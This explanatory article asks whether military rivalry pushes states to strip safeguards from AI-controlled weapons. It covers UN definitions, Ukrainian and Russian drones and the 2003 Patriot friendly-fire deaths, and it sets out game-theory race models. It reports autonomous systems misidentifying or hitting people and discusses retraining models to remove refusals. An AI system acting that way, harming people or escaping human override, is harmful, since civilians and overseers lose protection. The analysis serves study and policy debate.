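# Would military pressure lead states to remove safeguards on AI that controls weapons?

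## Safeguards on AI weapons and what it means to remove them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets, to guide drones after an enemy has jammed their radio, and to advise commanders on what to strike. Most of these systems carry limits of some kind. A drone may attack only inside a set area, or wait until a person approves the strike. A gun that shoots down missiles has a switch that stops it. Each of these is a safeguard: any feature, rule or agreement that limits what an AI-controlled weapon may do, or keeps a person able to stop it. Many people doubt that safeguards would survive a serious war, or even a serious arms race. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

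1. Some safeguards reduce military effectiveness.
2. A state that faces a rival puts a higher value on that effectiveness.
3. The state has the means to remove the safeguard.
4. Nothing stronger holds the state back, such as law, fear of accidents or resistance from its own officers.

If all four premises hold for a safeguard, the state removes it. If even one is false, the argument fails for that safeguard. The word "some" means the argument must be made separately for each safeguard. A code that keeps a captured drone from obeying its captors barely hinders its owner, so pressure gives the owner no reason to drop it. A rule that a person must approve every shot, however, may be a serious disadvantage in a fight that lasts seconds.

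### Where the argument came from

Isaac Asimov's science fiction gave robots three built-in laws: never harm a human being, obey human orders unless that would cause harm, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the other two. Readers of the Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer kept asking him whether real researchers followed these laws. In *On Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, Sawyer (1991) answered that they did not and would not, because the military pays for much of the research and wants ways to harm the people on the other side. He also doubted that there would ever be a natural moment to install such laws, since engineers approach machine intelligence by small degrees. Somebody would have to declare that one program needs no safeguards and the next one does, and he could not see who would.

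Brookings' *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* repeats the objection to Asimov's first law, which forbids robots to harm people, by noting that nobody puts a Hellfire missile on a Reaper drone so that it will avoid hurting people. But the essay also points out that Asimov's robots obey any human, and no army wants a robot that Osama bin Laden could command. So a military that rejects the first law still insists on strict limits on who may give the orders.

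Sawyer predicted that nobody would put safeguards in. The present argument is that states will remove safeguards already in place, which needs different evidence. Some defence officials have made this argument. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said his department would not delegate lethal authority to a machine but might have to reconsider if authoritarian regimes did. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 warns that speed and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". That is close to the argument's first two premises. But it is only a possibility, raised in a chapter about the future, and the same document describes serious moral and legal dilemmas in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official told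 reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

AI safety researchers hold a more general form of the view. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists races between developers among the "amplifiers" that worsen every other AI risk, because a race rewards whoever deploys before testing is complete. Others read the military record differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes weapons that armed forces deliberately run below their technical capacity, partly because autonomous systems can be hacked, can misread their surroundings and can hit the wrong target. If that is right, the first premise is false for many safeguards, since an army loses little by keeping a limit that also protects its own troops.

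### Autonomy, and where the human stands

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses nearly the same definition. Such weapons are older than the current debate. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them.

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon's attacks. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the weapon is active. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" matches its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons,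 so a supervised weapon is still an autonomous one. Software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the formal decision to a person is decision support, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even if the person relies on it heavily.

Governments disagree about whether to define an autonomous weapon by what it can do or by what its owner lets it do. The choice affects how to classify the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each attack. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous under a definition based on permission, but looks like an autonomous weapon with restrictions on its use under one based on capability.

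A United Nations group of governmental experts, which adopted its final report in September 2026, based its definition on capability. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair put on record that what matters is what a system can do, not the purpose of its design. The definition excludes weapons that strike a target, or a "specific group of targets", that people have determined. The group argued at length over that phrase. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account by a Korean campaigner who attended, reports that Pakistan, Brazil, Austria and the Red Cross wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan's delegate feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could count as a "specific group", so that a machine choosing its own victims from the profile would fall outside the definition. The group did not adopt that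 wording, but the chair's recorded understanding addresses much of the concern. Under it, a particular formation that staff have identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects from which the machine picks does not. It is unclear how much weight the chair's note will carry in a later dispute.

### Who can change a safeguard, and how fast

Whether a state can remove a safeguard depends mostly on where the safeguard is. The times below are rough estimates for a military that wants to remove it.

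| Where it sits | Examples | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Abort switch, self-destruct timer, coded lock | The maker or a military workshop | Hours for one weapon, months or more for a fleet |
| Weapon software | Geographic boundary, time window, cap on the number of attacks, a step that waits for approval | Operators, for settings; the maker or military programmers, for code | Minutes for a setting, days to months for tested code |
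| Behaviour trained into a model | Refusal to help plan an unlawful strike | The developer, or anyone who holds the model's files and can retrain it | Days to weeks |
| Contract terms | A ban on use in fully autonomous weapons | Buyer and seller together, or the buyer alone by changing supplier | Weeks to months |
| Military rules | Human approval, testing, legal review | A minister or senior commander | A day, by signature |
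| Law | Duties to spare civilians, a treaty limit | A legislature, or the treaty's members | Months to years |

Some limits could be built into either hardware or software. A time limit, for example, can be a mechanical timer or a line of code, and the mechanical timer takes longer to defeat. The best-known attempt to enforce a limit through hardware is the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" would be a software check on unlawful attacks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN group's December draft, asked states to limit which types of target a weapon may attack alone, for how long, over what area and how many times. It also asked them to make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself.

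Unlike the other safeguards, trained-in behaviour and contract terms depend partly on a private company. A military can retrain a model without the developer's help if it holds the model's files, but not if it can reach the model only through the developer's servers. Contract terms became a public issue in February 2026, when the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

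Military rules are the easiest safeguards to change, yet some weapons that could operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous in the field "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. A military could remove that safeguard without modifying the weapon. The Pentagon changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public disclosure, and outsiders learned of it from the press about two months later.

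Safeguards in treaty law, by contrast, are slow to add and slow to remove. The general laws of war already cover autonomous weapons: attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. No treaty adds limits specific to these weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November conference in Geneva ended with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules, under a procedure that lets any country block a decision. Russia and the United States had already cut material from the September report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts, which include the references to design and development and to predictability and reliability. The loss of "design" matters most here because a rule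 that covers only use leaves a manufacturer free to build a weapon with no abort switch. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control is important and that each state should decide its form. On that view, every safeguard beyond the general laws of war is a military rule that a minister can change in a day.

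### Four ways to lose a safeguard

Removing a safeguard means ending its effect, which can happen in four ways. The most obvious is deletion, as when a programmer erases a boundary from the code or a minister repeals a rule. A waiver keeps the limit in general but suspends it for a particular unit, weapon or emergency. A military can also leave an old weapon and its limits unchanged and buy a new weapon that lacks them. Finally, a safeguard can survive in name only, when a rule formally remains or a person stays at the console but no longer affects what the weapon does.

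A military can make several of these changes in a single memo, without public debate. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an order to speed up the fielding of weapons against drones, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. The order deletes a check by forbidding the services to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. It also creates a kind of waiver, directing officials to grant interim approvals where tests point to low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system before the paperwork is complete. Finally, it sets a target of 10 days for legal review. That may be ample for an interceptor that fires nets, but the review could become a formality for a weapon whose software nobody in the legal office understands. None of these changes is scandalous,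 since the targets are mostly machines, a second identical review may add little safety, and the department stated that the memo does not change the rules on operational use.

The removal of a safeguard is hardest to detect when a state replaces a weapon that has it with one that doesn't. In February 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a drone that can find, choose and strike a target without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence. Russia could do this without removing any safeguard from its piloted drones. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a safeguard was on. The Turkish company STM states that a human operator directs strikes by its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya against retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but STM disputes this.

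There is some recent evidence from inside the Pentagon that safeguards can survive in name only. Since 2021 the department has had six tenets for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, asked 10 officials on 10 AI projects about them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts. This is a small sample from a programme of more than 300 projects, some of the 10 were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The tenets are also guidance in a memo and were never binding, so some of what looks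 like decay may be a safeguard that was never fully put in place. That is closer to Sawyer's prediction than to the modern one.

Human control can also exist in name only, because automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can make approval a reflex. Delegates in Geneva argued over a version of this problem. According to OhmyNews, the United States wanted to reorder the phrase "human judgment and control" to put control first, and Egypt's delegate objected that a state could then claim compliance by adding a safety device to the machine. The reversed order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won a sentence under which people must judge what measures the law requires and carry them out in practice.

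### Two hard cases

Radar-guided guns such as the American Phalanx have defended ships since the 1970s. The crew sets the criteria and switches on the automatic mode, and the gun then tracks and fires at whatever meets them. It is an autonomous weapon because nobody on board chooses the particular missile it fires at. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, it would still count as one even though the crew controls the settings and the gun destroys objects. The human is on the loop, since a sailor can stop the gun, but how much this helps depends on the time available. In a few seconds, a sailor can shut down a gun that is plainly malfunctioning but cannot review each shot.

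If the gun also has a mode that waits for human consent, switching it to automatic removes a safeguard by waiving that consent, under rules that allow this in advance. The prediction that militaries will give up human approval when speed demands it therefore came true half a century ago for this class of weapon, with little protest. Other limits remained, since the gun has a short range, uses fixed targeting criteria and is mounted on a ship. Waiving human approval for a drone that searches a town for people would leave far fewer limits in place.

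A drone operator might pick out a parked bomber on a screen and approve the attack, then lose the radio link seconds before impact, leaving the drone to steer the rest of the way with its own camera. Ukraine's quadcopters worked in roughly this way in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 raid on Russian airfields. The operator chose the target and approved the strike, so there was a human in the loop and the drone is not an autonomous weapon. One delegation in Geneva defended this reading against a proposal that people must also set the moment of engagement. The delegation's speaker said in another United Nations transcript that the essential question is who determines the target.

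In those last seconds, the operator lost the override, the ability to call off the attack if a fuel crew walked up to the aircraft. The enemy's jammer caused the loss, but the decision that mattered came earlier, when someone chose whether the drone would carry on, turn away or destroy itself if it lost its link. A software update that makes the drone carry on removes a safeguard if an older version turned away, but if no version ever did, there was no such safeguard to remove.

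If the link fails sooner, it is unclear whether a commander's approval of the mission still covers the targets the drones choose. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones' software starts choosing single vehicles that might have belonged to the formation.

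## Do safeguards cost battles? Speed, jamming and numbers

The first premise, that some safeguards reduce military effectiveness, is easiest to defend for human approval of each attack. Approval takes time, usually needs a radio link, and occupies a person, so an enemy can exploit it by striking fast, jamming the link, or presenting more targets than the staff can look at. But approval does not always reduce effectiveness much. In Ukraine, the largest published gains come from software that still leaves the choice of target to a person.

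### Fifteen seconds

A missile flying at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 10 kilometres in 14.7 seconds. If hills or the horizon hide it until then, the defenders have under 15 seconds in all, and a person gets only what the radar and the interceptor leave over:

time to decide = (R − d)/v − d/u − s

Here R is the distance at which the radar first detects the missile, d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v and u are the speeds of the missile and the interceptor, and s is the time the radar needs to confirm the detection. Suppose confirmation takes 4 seconds, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point 11.8 seconds after detection. Subtracting 4 seconds for confirmation and 2 for the interceptor's flight leaves 5.8 seconds for a person. If the defenders want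 a second chance after a miss, they might aim the first shot to hit at 4 kilometres, which leaves the person 0.8 seconds.

A sailor can see a symbol and press a button in 5.8 seconds, but cannot check whether the symbol is right. The defenders can keep human approval and give up the second shot, or they can approve fire in advance by switching to automatic mode, as crews of radar-guided ship guns have done for decades.

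The result depends heavily on the detection distance, though. Each extra kilometre of warning adds about 1.5 seconds, so a radar that detects the missile at 20 kilometres leaves a person about 20 seconds. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second needs more than three minutes to cover the original 10 kilometres. The argument from speed is strong for close defence against fast missiles, and the same subtraction, in minutes, applies to nuclear warning. But it gives no reason to drop human approval for a drone that hunts parked trucks. A military can also gain time with better sensors and keep the safeguard.

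### When the link fails

Pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine by live video. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from a Washington research institute, explains why so many of these drones miss. Portable jammers block radio within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings also cut the signal, and the video can lag by two or three seconds, which is too long when the target is a moving vehicle.

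Machine guidance takes over that last stretch. The pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. It can usually lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside the jammer's range, so losing the link no longer matters much.

CSIS puts the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without such guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. On average, a unit uses six or seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent. These figures rest on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have a product to sell. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so it helps them less. Still, there is little doubt that guidance raises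 the success rate. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot described a 20-kilometre strike on an apparent Russian tank and said his unit "simply could not hit it" without the extra guidance.

These numbers measure the effect of steering by hand to the end, not of requiring human approval, since in nearly all these strikes a person chose the target and approved the attack before the software took over. They do count against a narrower safeguard, a rule that a drone must turn away or destroy itself whenever it loses contact with its operator, because that rule would give back most of the gain wherever the jammers work.

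Requiring human approval becomes a serious disadvantage when a drone loses its link before any target is in view, as can happen on a long flight or under wide-area jamming. The attacker can then send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is useless against moving targets, or let the software search for a target that no human has approved.

### How far the drones choose for themselves

Most AI-guided drones do not choose their own targets. Trench Art dates the large-scale spread of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and 2026 for mid-range winged drones, and both generally use the mark-and-follow method. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying in August 2026 that all the systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree.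 The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russian developers describe their Tyuvik attack drone similarly, saying that operators determine the target and the drone then strikes it by itself.

The clearest exception is Russia's V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The V2Us that Ukraine examined lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried a computer able to run recognition software. In combat, V2Us picked targets independently and flew in groups, using visual markings to coordinate. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, writes that the variants without communications hardware date from late 2025. If earlier V2Us had a radio, Russia only had to leave it out to end the operator's chance to intervene.

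Russia has since tried the idea on a cheaper, mass-produced drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 about six Molniyas flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They had cameras but no antennas and sent no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Operators had programmed the station as the destination and left the final aim point to software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, one drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing three civilians.

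Analysts disagree about whether the targeting in this attack was fully autonomous. Bondar told the New York Times that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. McAuliffe calls it partial autonomy, because people had picked the general area. The drone never reached the tank it was meant to hit, so the software's choice of target did not cause the three deaths. A pilot watching the video might still have pulled up or called off the attack, but the drone's design didn't allow anyone to do so.

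Ukraine has also taken some steps towards weapons that pick their own targets. A manufacturer confirmed that in a 2024 test ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off. McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, since some reports describe them as pre-programmed. According to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, Ukraine more recently tried a system that does pick its own targets, using it against fuel stores and military equipment in Crimea, though the country does not mass-produce it.

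Ukraine has kept human approval even in a war for its survival, but that may be because the software is not good enough yet. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that in battlefield tests the AI regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. A developer told the same outlet that both sides already have the capability and that he expected wider use within 18 months. An army gives up little by keeping the pilot's judgement while the software is worse than a pilot, so Ukraine's restraint is weak evidence that militaries will keep human approval once the software improves.

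Ukrainian officials have argued for both more autonomy and more caution. In a New York Times report that *Ukranian Drones* reproduces, Fedorov said that the government was trying to "stimulate development of every stage of autonomy" and that Ukraine risked defeat if it did not field AI drones quickly in large numbers. Yet the officers and manufacturers CSIS interviewed in 2025 wanted autonomy in everything except the decision to attack. According to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*, Robert Brovdi, who commands the drone forces, said in October 2026 that "humanity is losing control" of such weapons. His own units rely on ever more capable drones. Russian officials have said much less, and have grown quieter about their military AI since 2022. The position Russia took at the United Nations would permit almost any design.

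### More targets than reviewers

Fedorov also imagined a thousand operators running 100,000 or more small drones at once, or at least 100 each, according to Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja*. If 100 drones each find a target in the same minute and their operator spends 10 seconds on each one, the last drone waits almost 17 minutes for a decision. By then the target may have moved, and a small quadcopter may have run down its battery.

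If the targets appear over an hour instead, the same operator could review 360 of them at that pace. A pilot who flies each drone by hand could manage only a handful. As with jamming, most of the benefit comes from automating the flying, which a military can do while a person still approves each strike. Machine guidance also lets more people do the work, since training on the autonomous features takes between 30 minutes and a day, according to CSIS. Large numbers prevent a person from approving each strike mainly when many targets arrive together, or when the drones have no link to an operator.

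An overloaded army is more likely to shorten reviews than to abolish them. Israel has used AI to generate targets at scale in Gaza, and Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* notes that the faster pace can leave less time to check them. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The reviewer also sees only what the software has already selected. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and picks targets should itself count as a weapon system.

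### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Commanders themselves have a strong reason to keep weapons under control, because an uncontrolled weapon may kill their own people. In the best-documented example, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, attacked friendly planes during the invasion of Iraq.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They sent the automatic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. Following their rules of engagement, they fired a missile, which killed both men on board, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

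*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending jet because they covered models from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace. The planners of the return route had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

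The crew had about a minute to decide, ten times as long as a sailor would have in the missile calculation above. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. Having a human in the loop made no difference because the crew had no independent information with which to check the computer's classification.

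Soon afterwards another Patriot locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking missile, injuring nobody. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, suspicion fell on the battery's automated mode, in which the radar can lock on without an operator. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq. The pilot saw the missile and tried to dodge it, but died. The heading on the AI Incident Database's page for The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) attributes the death to a misclassification followed by approval to fire.

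US commanders then barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted identification signal, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft check its identification signal with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of failure in the identification equipment. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for "more operator involvement and control" along with new software, displays and training.

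This episode counts against the prediction that war leads states to remove safeguards, since commanders added one in the middle of a campaign. But the ban on automatic mode was the less useful part of the response. In the Tornado case, a crew had fired on bad information, and better displays, tighter criteria and a working link to headquarters would have helped more than another step requiring human consent.

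The ban had few military drawbacks in this war, however, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made hesitating to fire the safer policy. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. If Patriot computers had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, they would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four for each real ballistic missile. The ratio would be very different in a war with hundreds of incoming missiles, and the same board said heavy missile attacks would require the largely automatic design, according to MIT Technology Review. Misidentification also remains a problem. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both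 crew members ejected safely.

Fear of friendly fire also does little to protect people on the other side. A coalition weakens itself when one of its Patriots shoots down one of its Tornados, but Russia loses only one cheap drone when a Molniya hits an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia. Bondar finds that Russia kept refining its use of the V2U despite civilian casualties. An army's self-interest supports safeguards that protect its own forces, but the protection of civilians depends much more on law and on what the army's leaders care about.

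### Which safeguards are expensive

Requiring approval for each attack is the safeguard that best fits the first premise, but only against fast missiles at short range, beyond the reach of a radio link, or when many targets appear at once. It causes almost no disadvantage in a planned strike on a bridge.

Testing delays a weapon, and delay matters when the enemy changes its jammers and camouflage every few months. After Ukraine's 2025 raid on their airfields, the Russians put different paint and tyres on their aircraft to confuse image recognition, so software that passed a test in spring may fail in autumn. But an army that skips tests discovers the failures in combat, sometimes through its own casualties. Testing the Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles on ordinary friendly air traffic might well have shown, before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the system could mistake friendly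 aircraft for missiles. Commanders therefore have good reason to want short, repeated tests, even if they resent long ones.

The ability to abort is little military disadvantage while the drone's link to its operator holds, since the operator need not use it. Once the link is lost, the drone must abort without a command, and the number of good attacks this wastes depends on the design. Turning away at the first loss of signal wastes many. A timer that destroys the drone if it has found no target by the end of its planned flight wastes very few, and it also prevents the enemy from capturing an unexploded drone.

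Geographic limits have become easier to keep as navigation has improved. In the past, jamming satellite navigation usually left a drone unable to determine its position, so it could not reliably stay within a boundary. Drones can now find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, as the Ukrainian defence ministry describes in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The same method could keep a drone away from its own side's trenches, which every commander wants, or out of a residential district, which would stop it from striking any enemy launchers parked there.

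Codes that stop an enemy from using a captured weapon clearly benefit its owner, and Ukraine already uses them. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module, requires a PIN before each mission, and its targeting function does not work without one.

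## Does rivalry between states force safeguards off?

An army that would like to keep requiring human approval for its strikes may fear an enemy that no longer requires it. The second premise is based on this fear, and many people make the stronger claim that a state must remove its safeguards because its rival will. The table below shows when that claim is true. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep or remove a safeguard that makes their weapons less effective. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B.

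| | B keeps | B removes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B keeps its safeguard, state A gets a payoff of 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping it. If B removes its safeguard, A gets 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping it. A therefore does better by removing its safeguard whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both remove their safeguards and get 2, when they could have kept them and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, puts a defence minister in this position. The minister's worst outcome is to accept limits on autonomous drones while the rival quietly builds swarms of them.

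The table leaves out accidents. Let c be the harm from accidents that a state brings on itself by removing the safeguard. Removal is worth 4 − c or 2 − c to A, so A gains from it only if c is below 1. If c is above 1, both states keep the safeguard, even without a treaty or trust in each other.

The expected damage c is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do to the state that removed the safeguard. It covers friendly fire, hacked or runaway weapons, scandal at home and a war nobody ordered. If an accident would do 10 units of damage, c is 0.5 when the chance of one is 5 percent, and the state removes the safeguard. At 15 percent, c is 1.5 and the state keeps it.

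The threshold is 1 in both columns only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose that facing an unrestrained enemy with your own safeguards on is worth 0 instead of 1. A now gains 2 units by removing its safeguard if B has removed its own, but still only 1 if B has kept it. With c at 1.5, A keeps its safeguard as long as B does, and removes it if B removes its own. Robert Work, the former US deputy defense secretary, had this situation in mind when he asked how the United States would respond if competitors fielded "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. A's decision now depends on what B does, which it didn't in the original table, so a false report that B has removed its safeguard can lead both sides to remove theirs.

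### Why leaders may underestimate accidents

A safeguard hampers an army every day, but the accident it prevents may not happen for years. If removing it creates a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, there is an 82 percent chance of no disaster in ten years, which would make the decision look sound. A minister may also expect more blame for losing a battle than for an accident that happens after leaving office. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. Leaders weigh harm to foreign civilians only as far as they care about it or have to answer for it.

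Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race pay little attention to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players made unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

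In the fullest statistical models of the game, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was borderline significant. The researchers found both patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. Defence ministries also have more time and staff than people playing a game, and may act differently. Still, the players' behaviour looks more like matching a rival than like removing safeguards regardless of what the rival does.

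### Disasters that hit both sides

Some accidents, such as a malfunction that starts a war, would harm both rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of even a very large shared disaster would not deter every state, and names autonomous weapons as a plausible example.

The table can reproduce the reasoning if both states lose d as soon as either removes its safeguard. If B has already removed its safeguard, A gets 2 − d by removing its own and 1 − d by keeping it. A loses d either way, so it removes its safeguard however terrible the disaster would be. If B has kept its safeguard, A gets 4 − d by removing its own and 3 by keeping it, so a d above 1 deters A. A large shared danger therefore allows two stable outcomes: both states keep their safeguards or both remove them.

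Tan is pessimistic because of an assumption that the race is already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice before a race begins. According to Tan's summary, they find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

The cancellation also depends on the second removal adding no further danger. That is a poor assumption for weapons, since two armies with loosely controlled drones will have more accidents than one. It may be right for a single superintelligent machine that ends the contest one way or the other. If each removal lowers both states' payoffs by a further d, then once B has removed its safeguard, A gets 2 − 2d by removing its own and 1 − d by keeping it. A therefore does better to keep its safeguard if d is above 1.

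### How a race lowers safety

In the table a safeguard is either on or off, but in practice a state can also weaken one, for example by cutting testing by a third or shortening a review. The best-known model of such partial cuts comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that it could apply to other technology races in which being first brings a large advantage.

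Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

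Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The team also wins one race in n, and in that race the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

s = µ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

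Teams take full precautions if µ, the importance of skill relative to skipping precautions, is at least the enmity between teams (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n). When µ = 1 and the teams are bitter enemies (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams that are half as hostile (e = 0.5), it falls to zero. A larger µ also reduces the danger, because teams gain less by skipping precautions when skill counts for more.

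In this model, more information makes disaster more likely. If the two bitter enemies each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak gambles. The chance is also 67 percent if everyone's capability is public. In that case, the leading team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. When teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for a lot, extra competitors can reduce the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

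### Later models

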